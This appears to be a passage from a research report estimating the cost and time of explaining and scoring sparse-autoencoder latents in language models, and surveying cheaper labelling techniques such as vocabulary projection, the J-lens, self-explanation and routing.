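An accurate explanation may describe something that the subject model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then scored 100 latents from each dictionary. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

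A randomised model can have explainable latents because it still turns the same token into similar activations each time. A sparse autoencoder can then learn a latent for a particular word, and the explanation "this word" will be correct. Interpretability scores did not separate the trained models from the randomised ones, but Heap and colleagues found that counting the different tokens that activated each latent did. Latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few.

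Bricken and colleagues, however, found that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between trained and random models at their smallest model sizes than at their largest. Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than dictionaries for random ones. Like Lamsiyah and colleagues, they conclude only that average scores don't necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure that exists without training.

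Paulo and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the subject model. Their untrained sparse autoencoder got median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with about 0.75 for trained ones. These scores can therefore be used to distinguish an untrained dictionary from a trained one.

Partly random dictionaries are harder to recognise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary whose directions all had to stay close to their random starting points. Its average score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained dictionary of the same type.

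However, this control is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still lets it reach a similarity of 0.6 with some meaningful direction, whereas two unrelated directions in a model of that width typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers instead froze the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

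Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Their test used 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent, which would have made it easier for vague explanations to score well with either dictionary. Harder negatives might widen the gap between the dictionaries, but they didn't test this.

### What a defensible score costs

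A reasonable test of a single explanation would use 100 activating passages from the whole activation range, 100 random negatives and 100 hard negatives, with both detection and fuzzing. The table compares this test with cheaper and stricter ones. The costs are calculated from Paulo and colleagues' 2025 prices for Llama 70B and exclude the cost of writing the explanations.

| Test of each latent | Scorer's judgements | Cost per million latents | Relative cost |
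|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on five passages | 5 | $290 | 1 |
| Detection and fuzzing, without hard negatives | 400 | $25,300 | 86 |
| Detection and fuzzing, with hard negatives | 600 | $37,900 | 129 |
| Detection on 30,000 random negatives | 30,000 | $1.8 million | 6,000 |

The defensible test costs about 130 times as much as the cheapest one. If writing a million explanations costs $500 to $1,600, as estimated earlier, the whole job costs 20 to 50 times as much as the writing alone.

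Checks on the pipeline itself add little to this cost. Running the full test on five draws for 250 latents would cost about $50, including the explanations. A random control needs another dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of theirs on a single A100. Neither cost depends on how many latents the project labels. Measuring only a dictionary's average quality would also avoid most of the per-latent cost, since the full test on 1,000 randomly chosen latents would cost about $40.

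## What would full coverage of a frontier model cost?

At late-2026 prices, explaining every latent in a 34-million-latent dictionary and testing each explanation thoroughly would cost about $90,000 to $11 million. For a billion latents, the range is roughly $6 million to $320 million. Most of the spread comes from the choice of explainer and scorer, and from whether the scorer reasons before it answers. These totals are calculations and exclude the cost of training the dictionary.

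### The bill at published rates

The rates that researchers published in 2024 and 2025 give the following totals if every latent is live.

| Work | 1 million latents | 34 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on 100 passages, Llama 70B | $5,900 | $200,000 | $5.9 million |
| Detection on 100 passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $55,000 | $1.9 million | $55 million |
| 50 candidate explanations, scored by simulation | $46,000 | $1.6 million | $46 million |

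The detection rates come from Paulo and colleagues and exclude the cost of writing the explanations. The last row uses the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid. A latent would cost half as much because it has only one polarity. The middle column overstates the cost for Anthropic's widest dictionary, in which about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live.

### The bill at late-2026 prices

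Token prices have fallen unevenly since then. OpenRouter's *Meta*, a page that compares providers of Llama 3.3 70B, listed input prices from $0.10 to $0.72 per million tokens in November 2026. The cheapest provider charged $0.32 for output. The lowest input price is now less than a third of the roughly $0.34 that Paulo and colleagues' table implies for a similar model. Claude Sonnet's prices have fallen by only a third, from $3 for input and $15 for output to $2 and $10, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

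Using a small model saves more. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and half as much for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna at the same discounted price.

Discounts for repeated text greatly affect the cost of scoring. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, about 595 of the 850 input tokens in each request are repeated, and in the fuzzing test about 710 of 980 are. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a minimum of 512 repeated tokens for a discount on Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so both tests qualify. Neither would qualify on the older Haiku 4.5, where the minimum is 4,096. A project that trimmed its instructions to 500 tokens would lose the discount and pay more.

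The discount has also grown for some models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* listed repeated tokens at 10% of the normal input price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure is now 5% for Sonnet 5.5, but still 10% for Haiku 5.5.

The next table prices a full job for each latent, consisting of one explanation and the 600-judgement test from the previous section. The calculated total per latent is about 114,000 input tokens, 78,000 of them repeated, and 1,500 output tokens. The explanation accounts for 4,600 of the input tokens, the upper end of the earlier estimate.

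| Work | 1 million latents | 34 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting examples at one layer | $25 | $4,800 | $3.5 million |
| Detection on 100 passages, Llama 3.3 70B | $1,800 | $60,000 | $1.8 million |
| Detection on 100 passages, Sonnet 5.5 | $36,000 | $1.2 million | $36 million |
| 25 candidate explanations, scored by simulation | $7,200 | $240,000 | $7.2 million |
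| Full job, Haiku 5.5 | $2,600 | $87,000 | $2.6 million |
| Full job, Llama 3.3 70B | $12,000 | $410,000 | $12 million |
| Full job, Sonnet 5.5 | $48,000 | $1.6 million | $48 million |
| Full job, Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning | $320,000 | $11 million | $320 million |

The full-job figures for Claude assume batch prices and a discount on every repeated token. The detection rows assume neither, so they are directly comparable with the first table. The Llama rows use prices from the cheapest provider, which lists no discount for repeated text. All rows assume that the newer models split text into about as many tokens as the older ones.

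At Paulo and colleagues' prices for Llama 3.1 70B, the full job would have cost about $39,000 per million latents. With Haiku 5.5, it costs about a fifteenth as much. This comparison assumes that Haiku 5.5 scores explanations at least as well as Llama. That is likely because Haiku 5.5 is about two years newer, but a project should check Haiku's scores against human ratings before relying on them.

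Reasoning could cancel most of the saving. If Sonnet 5.5 writes 460 tokens per scoring request, as Sonnet 4.6 did in the protein study, the cost is almost seven times higher (last row). Agents that run their own experiments would cost about $9 million for 34 million latents and $260 million for a billion, at the $0.26 per latent estimated earlier for DAFI.

The simulation row recalculates the cost of Choi and colleagues' method for one polarity, using Haiku 5.5 at batch prices as the explainer and an A100 at $1.35 an hour, the price listed in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). Choi and colleagues paid about $1.79 an hour. A new project couldn't copy their set-up exactly because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, but a much newer model may match the original explainer without fine-tuning.

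### Collection depends on how the latents are arranged

The collection row is higher than the earlier estimate because the full job needs 140 activating examples per latent instead of 40. Both estimates use a subject model with 50 billion active parameters and the 1/N rule for the rarest latents.

Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, which would raise the cost of collection by 29%.

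A billion latents at one layer would cost $3.5 million to search, more than the full job on Haiku 5.5. If the same latents were spread evenly over 80 layers, the search would cost only about $44,000. Each layer would have 12.5 million latents, so the rarest would be 80 times as common and the search would need one-eightieth as much text. Encoder compute per token would be the same in both cases.

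The cost of explaining and scoring depends only on the number of latents, not on their arrangement. A set of dictionaries covering every layer is closer to full coverage, though many of its latents would duplicate each other.

### How long would it take?

Generating one explanation and running 120 five-passage tests would take 518 seconds per latent at the speeds EleutherAI measured for Llama 3 70B on one RTX A6000. At that rate, a million latents would take 144,000 GPU-hours, 34 million would take 4.9 million GPU-hours, and a billion would take 144 million GPU-hours.

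These timings already include a form of prompt caching, in which the server keeps its intermediate results for repeated text and processes only the new text. Most of the remaining inefficiency probably comes from handling requests one at a time. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but one read can serve many requests, so large batches keep the chip computing instead of waiting for memory.

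With full batching and caching, arithmetic limits the speed, and the full job processes about 38,000 tokens per latent. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 5.3 × 10¹⁵ operations for this, which take about 10.5 seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. This is 49 times as fast as EleutherAI's measurement. An H100 does arithmetic about six times as fast as an A6000, so batching would account for roughly another factor of eight. If the chips reached only a fifth of the assumed speed, as Goodfire's did during collection, each latent would take about 50 seconds.

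Choi and colleagues used 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation to score almost 23 million candidate explanations with their small fine-tuned scorer. They spread the work over 64 A100s, which works out to about 45 hours.

#### Limits on API use

A project that buys tokens from a provider is constrained by the provider's rate limits instead of its own chips. Choi and colleagues used two explainers and faced the first constraint with one and the second with the other.

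Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the limits for customers in the highest standard tier as 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute on Haiku 5.5. Tokens read from the cache don't count towards the input limit. The full job needs 121 requests per latent, so the request limit caps throughput at about 107 latents a minute. The input limit alone would allow 277, and the output limit more than 1,300.

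Caching therefore cuts the cost more than it speeds up the work. Without it, the input limit would allow 87 latents a minute, and caching raises that by only about a quarter before the request limit applies. Putting more than five passages in each request would raise the rate more. If the scorer reasons at length, the output limit reduces the rate to about 36 latents a minute.

Batch jobs in the same tier have a separate limit of 500,000 waiting requests, enough for about 4,100 latents. A million latents would take 10 days if the queue emptied every hour, or eight months if it emptied once a day. OpenAI similarly caps the number of input tokens waiting in batch jobs. Anthropic also limits spending in this tier to $200,000 a month. At that rate, the full job of 34 million latents on Sonnet 5.5 would take eight months, even with no other limits.

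The table gives calculated times for each approach. The first three full-job rows exclude collection, and the simulation row covers only scoring.

| Approach | 1 million latents | 34 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full job, one A6000, one request at a time | 16 years | 560 years | 16,000 years |
| Full job, Llama 70B on 1,000 H100s, ideal batching | 3 hours | 4 days | 4 months |
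| Full job, Haiku 5.5, highest standard tier | 6 days | 7 months | 18 years |
| Simulation of 25 candidates, 64 A100s | 2 days | 10 weeks | 5.6 years |
| Collection at one layer, 1,000 H100s | 33 seconds | 1.7 hours | 7.6 weeks |

These limits are negotiable. Customers on Anthropic's custom tier have no monthly spending cap, and a developer that labels its own model can use its own chips and scorer. A large developer's throughput depends mainly on how many chips it decides to divert from other work.

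### How does the bill grow with the subject model?

A larger subject model can raise the bill in four ways, and researchers have measured only some of them.

The cost of running the subject model is the most predictable, and it grows in proportion to the number of active parameters. It affects collection but not the explainer or scorer, and even for collection the amounts are small. Choi and colleagues' price leaves out the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens of web text. By calculation, this would take about 130 H100-hours and cost $360, including the 30-token chat prefix they added to every 65-token passage. Running a subject model 50 times the size would cost about $18,000.

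The number of latents, N, matters much more. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, but their results don't give a general rule for how N grows with model size. The last column of the next table therefore assumes that N grows in proportion to the number of active parameters. The table also assumes that layer width grows with the cube root of the number of parameters and that all the latents are at one layer.

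| | 50 billion parameters, 34 million latents | 500 billion parameters, 34 million latents | 500 billion parameters, 340 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | $4,800 | $16,000 | $940,000 |
| Full job, Haiku 5.5 | $87,000 | $87,000 | $870,000 |
| Total | $92,000 | $103,000 | $1.8 million |

Making the subject model ten times as large adds only about 12% to the total if the number of latents stays fixed. If the number of latents grows too, the total rises about 20-fold. Explaining and scoring grow in proportion to N, while collection grows faster.

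Longer passages could also be expensive. A latent in a capable model might depend on something several pages back, such as an instruction or an earlier step in an argument. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per passage, the full job on Haiku 5.5 would cost about 13 times as much. Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes in passage length made little difference to scores, but they argued that longer passages would require either fewer examples or a much stronger explainer.

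Larger models may also have latents that are harder to explain. Paulo and colleagues reason that explaining a latent from its inputs means approximating the computation that leads to it, which may be difficult when the subject model is highly capable. If so, a project would need a stronger explainer, and probably a stronger scorer. Compared with Haiku 5.5, the full job costs about 18 times as much with Sonnet 5.5 and about 70 times as much with Claude Fable 5.2.

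The measurements so far show limited gains from stronger explainers. On Gemma 2 9B, explanations from Llama 8B had a median fuzzing score of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for Llama 70B and 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human. The median score rose from 0.73 with ten examples to 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60. Asking Llama 70B to reason before writing an explanation took longer and didn't significantly improve the scores. But these tests used a small subject model, so the gains could be larger on a frontier model.

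Comparisons between subject models are also inconclusive. In 2024, EleutherAI found that explanations for Llama 3 8B scored worse than those for GPT-2, and suggested that the Llama dictionary was too small or that its latents needed more complex explanations. A later dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, with 262,000 latents, had a median fuzzing score of 0.81 in Paulo and colleagues' tests, higher than any of their Gemma dictionaries. This makes it more plausible that the earlier Llama dictionary was too small. A good test would hold dictionary quality constant across different-sized models in one family.

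### Is that a lot for a frontier developer?

Labelling looks affordable beside the cost of training a frontier model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The full job for 34 million latents costs between 0.01% and 1.1% as much as a billion-dollar run. For a billion latents, including collection at one layer, the figure is 0.6% with Haiku 5.5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning.

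Training the dictionary may cost more than labelling it. The earlier estimate for a billion-latent dictionary was 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations for just one part of the training. At current H100 prices, that would cost about $21 million, several times the cost of collection and the full job on Haiku 5.5. A cheaper explainer would therefore do little to reduce the total cost.

Time is a tighter constraint, because developers now release new versions within months. CloudZero, which sells cloud cost management software, says GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's price list included GPT-6.2 Astra by 21 November, at most 79 days later. Anthropic's rate limits now cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

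With ideal batching, a thousand H100s could finish the full job for 34 million latents well within 79 days. Haiku 5.5 would take about seven months in the highest standard tier. A billion latents at one layer would need about 2,200 H100s for the whole 79 days, including collection. The part of dictionary training priced above would need another 4,100. Researchers would also want the explanations before release, in time to influence the decision to deploy the model.

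### Do dictionaries and explanations carry over?

A new version of a model doesn't necessarily need a new dictionary. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. The autoencoders reconstructed activations well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for Gemma 2B. Lieberum and colleagues also found good transfer for Gemma 2 9B.

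This is encouraging for versions that share most of their training. It may not apply to a model trained from scratch, because there is no reason to expect its activations to use the same directions. Developers rarely disclose whether a new version was trained from scratch. Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the old explanations still hold, since a latent can remain useful for rebuilding activations while responding to somewhat different text.

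Retraining the dictionary would lose most of the old labels even if the subject model hadn't changed. At the 30% overlap reported earlier for dictionaries with different random seeds, a project with 34 million latents would need new explanations for almost 24 million, at a cost of about $1.1 million with Sonnet 5.5. Continuing to train the old dictionary on the new model's activations would probably preserve more of the labels, because the latents would start from their previous directions.

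Reusing explanations saves little if the project retests them all, because writing them accounts for only about 9% of the cost of the full job on Haiku 5.5, and testing accounts for the rest. It would be cheaper to run both versions of the subject model on the same text and compare when each latent is active. This requires no explainer or scorer and would cost roughly $10,000 for 34 million latents, about twice the price of one collection run. The project could then explain and test only the latents whose activity had changed. If 10% had changed, the full job on Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $160,000 instead of $1.6 million. The comparison would miss any latent that is active on the same text as before but now affects the model's output differently.

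## How can explanations be made cheaper?

Most techniques for cutting the price per latent make explanations cheaper to write. On Haiku 5.5, writing accounts for only about $240 of the $2,600 total cost per million latents, so making it free would save 9%. A technique saves much more if it also replaces the usual test, or if one explanation can cover several latents.

Distilled explainers and embedding scores, described earlier, keep the pipeline and put cheaper models in it. The techniques below skip part of the pipeline.

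### Reading a latent's output weights

A language model picks its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a latent's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the latent makes more or less likely, assuming that later layers leave the direction alone:

**w = W · norm(d)**

Here d is the latent's direction, norm is the model's final normalisation step, W is the unembedding matrix, and w has one score per token. No text has to go through the subject model.

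*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. VocabProj gives the explainer, GPT-4o mini, the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and asks for an explanation. TokenChange runs the subject model on 32 short random prompts with and without the latent amplified, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

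The explanations went through two tests, one of what activates the latent and one of how the latent affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the first five activate the latent more on average than the other five. In the output test, the subject model writes text with the latent amplified, and again with each of two random latents amplified. A judge then picks which of the three sets of text matches the explanation, so guessing scores 33%.

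The table gives the pass rates in per cent, with the input test first and the output test second.

| Basis of the explanation | Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream latents | Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward latents | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 71 / 46 |
| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 74 / 44 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | 53 / 63 | 24 / 47 | 72 / 44 |
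| All three, in one prompt | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 86 / 42 |
| All three explanations, joined | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 85 / 45 |

For latents in Gemma's residual stream, the two output methods together scored within 4 points of activating examples on the input test and much higher on the output test. For feed-forward latents, they passed the input test less than half as often as activating examples did. A project that skipped the search for examples would therefore lose little in the residual stream but a lot in the feed-forward layers. VocabProj also did worse in early layers, where many later layers can still change a direction's effect.

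Combining the methods worked best. For Gemma's residual stream, adding the VocabProj tokens to a prompt with activating examples raised the input score from 57% to 67%. At Haiku 5.5's batch price, the extra 250 or so tokens would cost about $13 per million latents, which is probably one of the cheapest improvements available in the pipeline.

The input and output sides of a latent can also differ in meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". When they compared 100 pairs of explanations by hand, 41% were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, the output side either added a different aspect or stated the concept more generally. *Automating interpretability with agents* checked 50 standard explanations for a Gemma 2 dictionary and judged that 38% failed, some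 because they described inputs when the latent was about predicting an output.

#### What the savings are worth

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding activating examples for every feed-forward neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, and that VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴, about 140 times fewer. But at the H100 speed and current price used earlier, finding the examples takes only 78 seconds and costs about 6 cents. The VocabProj estimate matches the operation count of the matrix multiplication alone, so it leaves out the explainer, which both methods need and which costs far more.

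Their figure for TokenChange, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations, looks too low. Per neuron, it is less than a tenth of the compute Gemma 2 2B needs to process one token, but the method runs 1,024 tokens with each neuron amplified. Counting those runs gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, 33 times as many as the search for examples. The compute TokenChange needs grows with the number of latents and the size of the subject model. For a subject model with 50 billion active parameters, the runs would cost about $160 per million latents.

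VocabProj is cheap at any scale. One H100 would take about 80 minutes, at a cost of about $4, to project a billion latents from a residual stream 8,192 wide onto a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. If Haiku 5.5 then reads about 500 tokens per latent and writes 30, the explanations cost about $33 per million, a seventh of the usual price.

The two tests could save more than the explanations do, because they generate their own text and need no stored examples. By a rough calculation for the same subject model, with Haiku 5.5 writing the sentences and judging the results, the two tests together would cost about $230 per million latents, compared with about $2,400 for the 600-judgement test. For a billion latents at one layer, VocabProj and these tests would cost about $260,000, compared with $6.1 million for collection and the full job. The $260,000 would roughly double if the chips ran at a fifth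 of the assumed speed, which is likely when a model is generating text.

Such a project would yield much less information about each explanation. The input test gives only a pass or a fail, and an explanation that is far too broad can easily pass. For the latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" would pass if one of the five sentences contained "don't stop". The test also doesn't estimate how often an explanation produces false positives in ordinary text.

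#### Finding inputs for dead latents

Output weights can also help with latents the search never found. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each one, they wrote 150 sentences based on its output explanations and made 1,450 random combinations of its top and bottom tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the feed-forward ones.

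Almost three-quarters of the revived latents responded to a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and one token. This suggests a shortcut that the study didn't try. A project could run every token in the vocabulary once after the marker, about 300,000 tokens in all, and check every latent at the same time. A response to such an odd prompt doesn't show what the latent does in ordinary text, but it gives the project a starting point.

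### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what later layers do to a direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced it for reading a model's activations. At each layer ℓ, it estimates how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final layer, on average:

**J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)**

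The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards, so it measures which tokens a direction tends to make the model produce, both next and later in the text. Researchers multiply a direction by the resulting matrix for its layer, J(ℓ), project the product onto the vocabulary, and read the top few tokens as a description. VocabProj is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix.

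The matrices need to be fitted only once for each subject model, and the cost doesn't depend on the number of latents. If each prompt has 128 tokens and each dimension of the residual stream needs one backward pass, fitting them for a model with 50 billion active parameters would take about 58 H100-hours, or $160. Fewer prompts may be enough, since *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, used only 25 prompts per model for models with up to about 280 billion parameters.

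The lens has three limits that matter for labelling. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token, although the Anthropic paper describes extensions to phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features also lie outside the part of the residual stream that the lens reads well, according to the paper. A project could get a word list for every latent in a dictionary for a few dollars, but many of the lists would probably be meaningless.

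Two revisions improve the readouts with almost no extra computation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes the backward pass so that errors build up less. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. The advantage was largest on the biggest model tested and absent on the smallest ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which makes the same change to the backward pass, groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. They report that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

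Once a lens is fitted, applying it to every neuron of a small model takes almost no compute. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B has 442,368 neurons. Projecting them all takes an estimated one second of arithmetic on an H100.

#### How good are the readouts?

Lens readouts can reveal things that activating examples don't. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" to the output, both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Passages about hacking and scripture seem unrelated without knowing what the neuron adds, and Choi and colleagues' explanation of when it activates doesn't mention John.

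That neuron also shows why weights alone aren't quite enough. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and its sign determines which of two opposite sets of tokens the neuron promotes. This neuron writes to the output only when its activation is negative, which researchers have to learn from its activations. Latents don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

The evidence that J-lens readouts are useful is encouraging but indirect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their activating passages, automated explanations and J-lens readouts, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because all three sources informed the selection, the result doesn't show how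 much the lens contributed.

The lens doesn't work everywhere, either. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that, on one measure, it did worse than a plain projection at all 11 layers tested. The first attempt used only 30 text sequences, but refitting the lens on 150 barely changed the result. GPT-2 is small and old, so this is weak evidence about current models. The tests of the R-lens and J++ lens also measure how well they read activations in context, and nobody seems to have run lens readouts of dictionary latents through the input and output tests above. A labelling project would want to do that on a sample first.

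Describing what a neuron writes also leaves out when it activates. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in a Qwen model. Using the resulting descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and agents cost far more than a projection, but predicting when a neuron will activate requires information about its inputs.

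### Asking the subject model

Self-explanation uses the subject model as its own explainer. Researchers give it a prompt such as "What is the meaning of the word X?" and replace the activation at X with the latent's direction. The model then answers as though the direction were a word. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko et al., 2024) applied this idea to dictionary latents.

This skips the search for examples and the separate explainer. If researchers try four strengths and each attempt takes 50 tokens, a subject model with 50 billion active parameters could explain a million latents for about $30 at the assumed chip speed, or $150 at a fifth of that speed. The price rises with the size of the subject model, so for a very large one it could easily exceed the $240 it costs to explain latents from examples with Haiku 5.5. Researchers also need access to the subject model's internals.

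The strength of the inserted direction matters because the model may ignore a weak one and produce nonsense with a strong one. In a related experiment on Qwen3 8B, the *Neuron Persona Library* amplified each of the model's 442,368 neurons in turn, in both directions, and asked the model "Who are you?" It started with a strong push and retried with weaker ones if the reply was incoherent, which took 1.9 million replies. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the results.

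In 34,220 cases, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it claim to be a smallpox virus. Another 4% of the replies were off topic. Pushing most neurons revealed little, at least with this one question. Generating the replies would have taken at most 13 H100-hours at the slower speed, or about $37, which is cheap for an experiment this large.

The replies were also somewhat unstable. Under strong pushes, about a third of them changed when the only difference was which other requests ran in the same batch. Clear personas were more stable, and reruns reproduced 536 of 580. A model's answer about an inserted direction is only a hypothesis about what the direction does, so it needs the same testing as any other explanation.

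### Simple rules and routing

Some latents can be explained without a language model. If a latent is active only on one token, or only at the first position in a text, a short program can detect this from the stored activations and generate the explanation.

For the latents they fit, rules save more than the other techniques because they also replace the scorer. If the rule is "active on the token *coffee*", a program can check it against all 10 million tokens of a typical collection run and count its missed activations and false alarms exactly. This test is much stronger than 600 judgements by a language model and costs almost nothing, but it requires sparse storage.

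The total saving equals the share of latents that rules can handle. That share probably depends heavily on the layer, since Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models respond to a wider variety of tokens.

The remaining latents can get different prompts depending on their type. The Auto-Interpretability Router uses a small embedding model to sort latents into eight types, according to whether the pattern lies in the active token, the token before or after it, a short, medium or long stretch of text, or the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. For each type, it takes the corresponding snippets from a latent's ten strongest examples and scores how similar they are to one another, lowering the score if they also resemble snippets from other latents. The explainer receives only the snippets for the highest-scoring type.

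In an experiment on 500 latents from *Gemma Scope 2*'s dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B, the router used 9 times fewer tokens than Neuronpedia's prompt and 60 times fewer than a prompt in OpenAI's original format. On average, it also scored slightly higher on fuzzing than the better of these two standard prompts.

One latent in the experiment was active on the slash in "coffee/tea" and on no other slash. Neuronpedia's prompt produced the explanation "or", which scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. When the router chose a short stretch of text, the explainer produced "coffee or tea", which scored 0.9. But the router can also leave out context that the explainer needs. For a latent about big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how fast algorithms run, the router passed on only a list of O's, and the explainer described the latent as being about exclamations of surprise.

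Routing may account for less of the saving than it seems, because the router's prompt also dropped the worked examples and step-by-step reasoning that made the standard prompts long. The experiment didn't include an equally short prompt without routing, so it can't separate the two effects. Each explanation was also scored on only 20 passages, too few to judge individual cases.

A variant of the router skips latents whose examples have nothing in common and latents best described by the tokens they promote or suppress. Its average score was much higher, mostly because it left out latents that were bound to score badly on fuzzing. The skipping rule is a cheap way to flag explanations that will probably fail, but the higher average doesn't mean the remaining explanations improved.

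### Explaining near-duplicates together

Dictionaries contain many latents that mean almost the same thing, so a project could group these latents and write one explanation for each group. It can find the groups by comparing the latents' directions, which costs about $30 for 34 million latents at one layer by the earlier estimate.

Latents with similar directions may behave differently, so each one in a group needs a brief check against the shared explanation. Suppose a project fully explains and tests one latent in each group of five, and checks the other four with 20 judgements each. The average cost on Haiku 5.5 then falls by 78%, from $2,600 to about $580 per million latents.

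The share of a dictionary that falls into such groups depends on how researchers built it. In Mudide and colleagues' routed dictionaries, 5% to 10% of latents had a near copy. If these come in pairs, grouping them saves at most 5%. Grouping should save far more in sets of dictionaries that cover every layer, because the same concept often appears at many layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that neurons with similar outputs could share the output half of an explanation even if they respond to different text.

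Grouping is riskier for latents that split from a more general one. A single explanation could cover all eleven San Francisco latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary, but it would lose the distinctions gained by widening the dictionary. Checking the explanation on twenty ordinary passages wouldn't reveal the loss, because random passages are rarely about San Francisco. The check would need passages that activate the other latents in the group.

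### Which savings can be combined?

The prices below cover only writing explanations, using Haiku 5.5 at batch prices and a subject model with 50 billion active parameters. Rules and grouping also reduce the cost of testing.

| Technique | What it skips | Cost or saving per million latents | Main loss in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt with examples | Nothing | $240 | Often misses the latent's effect on outputs |
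| VocabProj | Search for examples | $33 | Weak in early layers and on inputs to feed-forward latents |
| J-lens or R-lens | Search for examples | $33, plus about $160 per model | Single-token concepts, many latents out of reach |
| TokenChange | Search for examples | About $180 | Weak on inputs to feed-forward latents |
| Self-explanation | Search and explainer | $30 to $150 | Sensitive to strength, answers can be unstable |
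| Router | Most of the prompt | 9 to 60 times fewer tokens | Can remove necessary context |
| Simple rules | Explainer and scorer | Nearly all of the $2,600, where a rule fits | None if checked on all stored text |
| Groups of five | Four of five explanations, most tests | $2,020 of the $2,600 | Can erase real differences |

Rules, grouping and routing work well together because each acts on what the previous one leaves. If we assume that rules handle 20% of the latents and the rest fall into pairs, the full job would cost about $1,070 per million instead of $2,600. Routing would then shorten the prompts for the remaining explanations, saving at most about $90 more.

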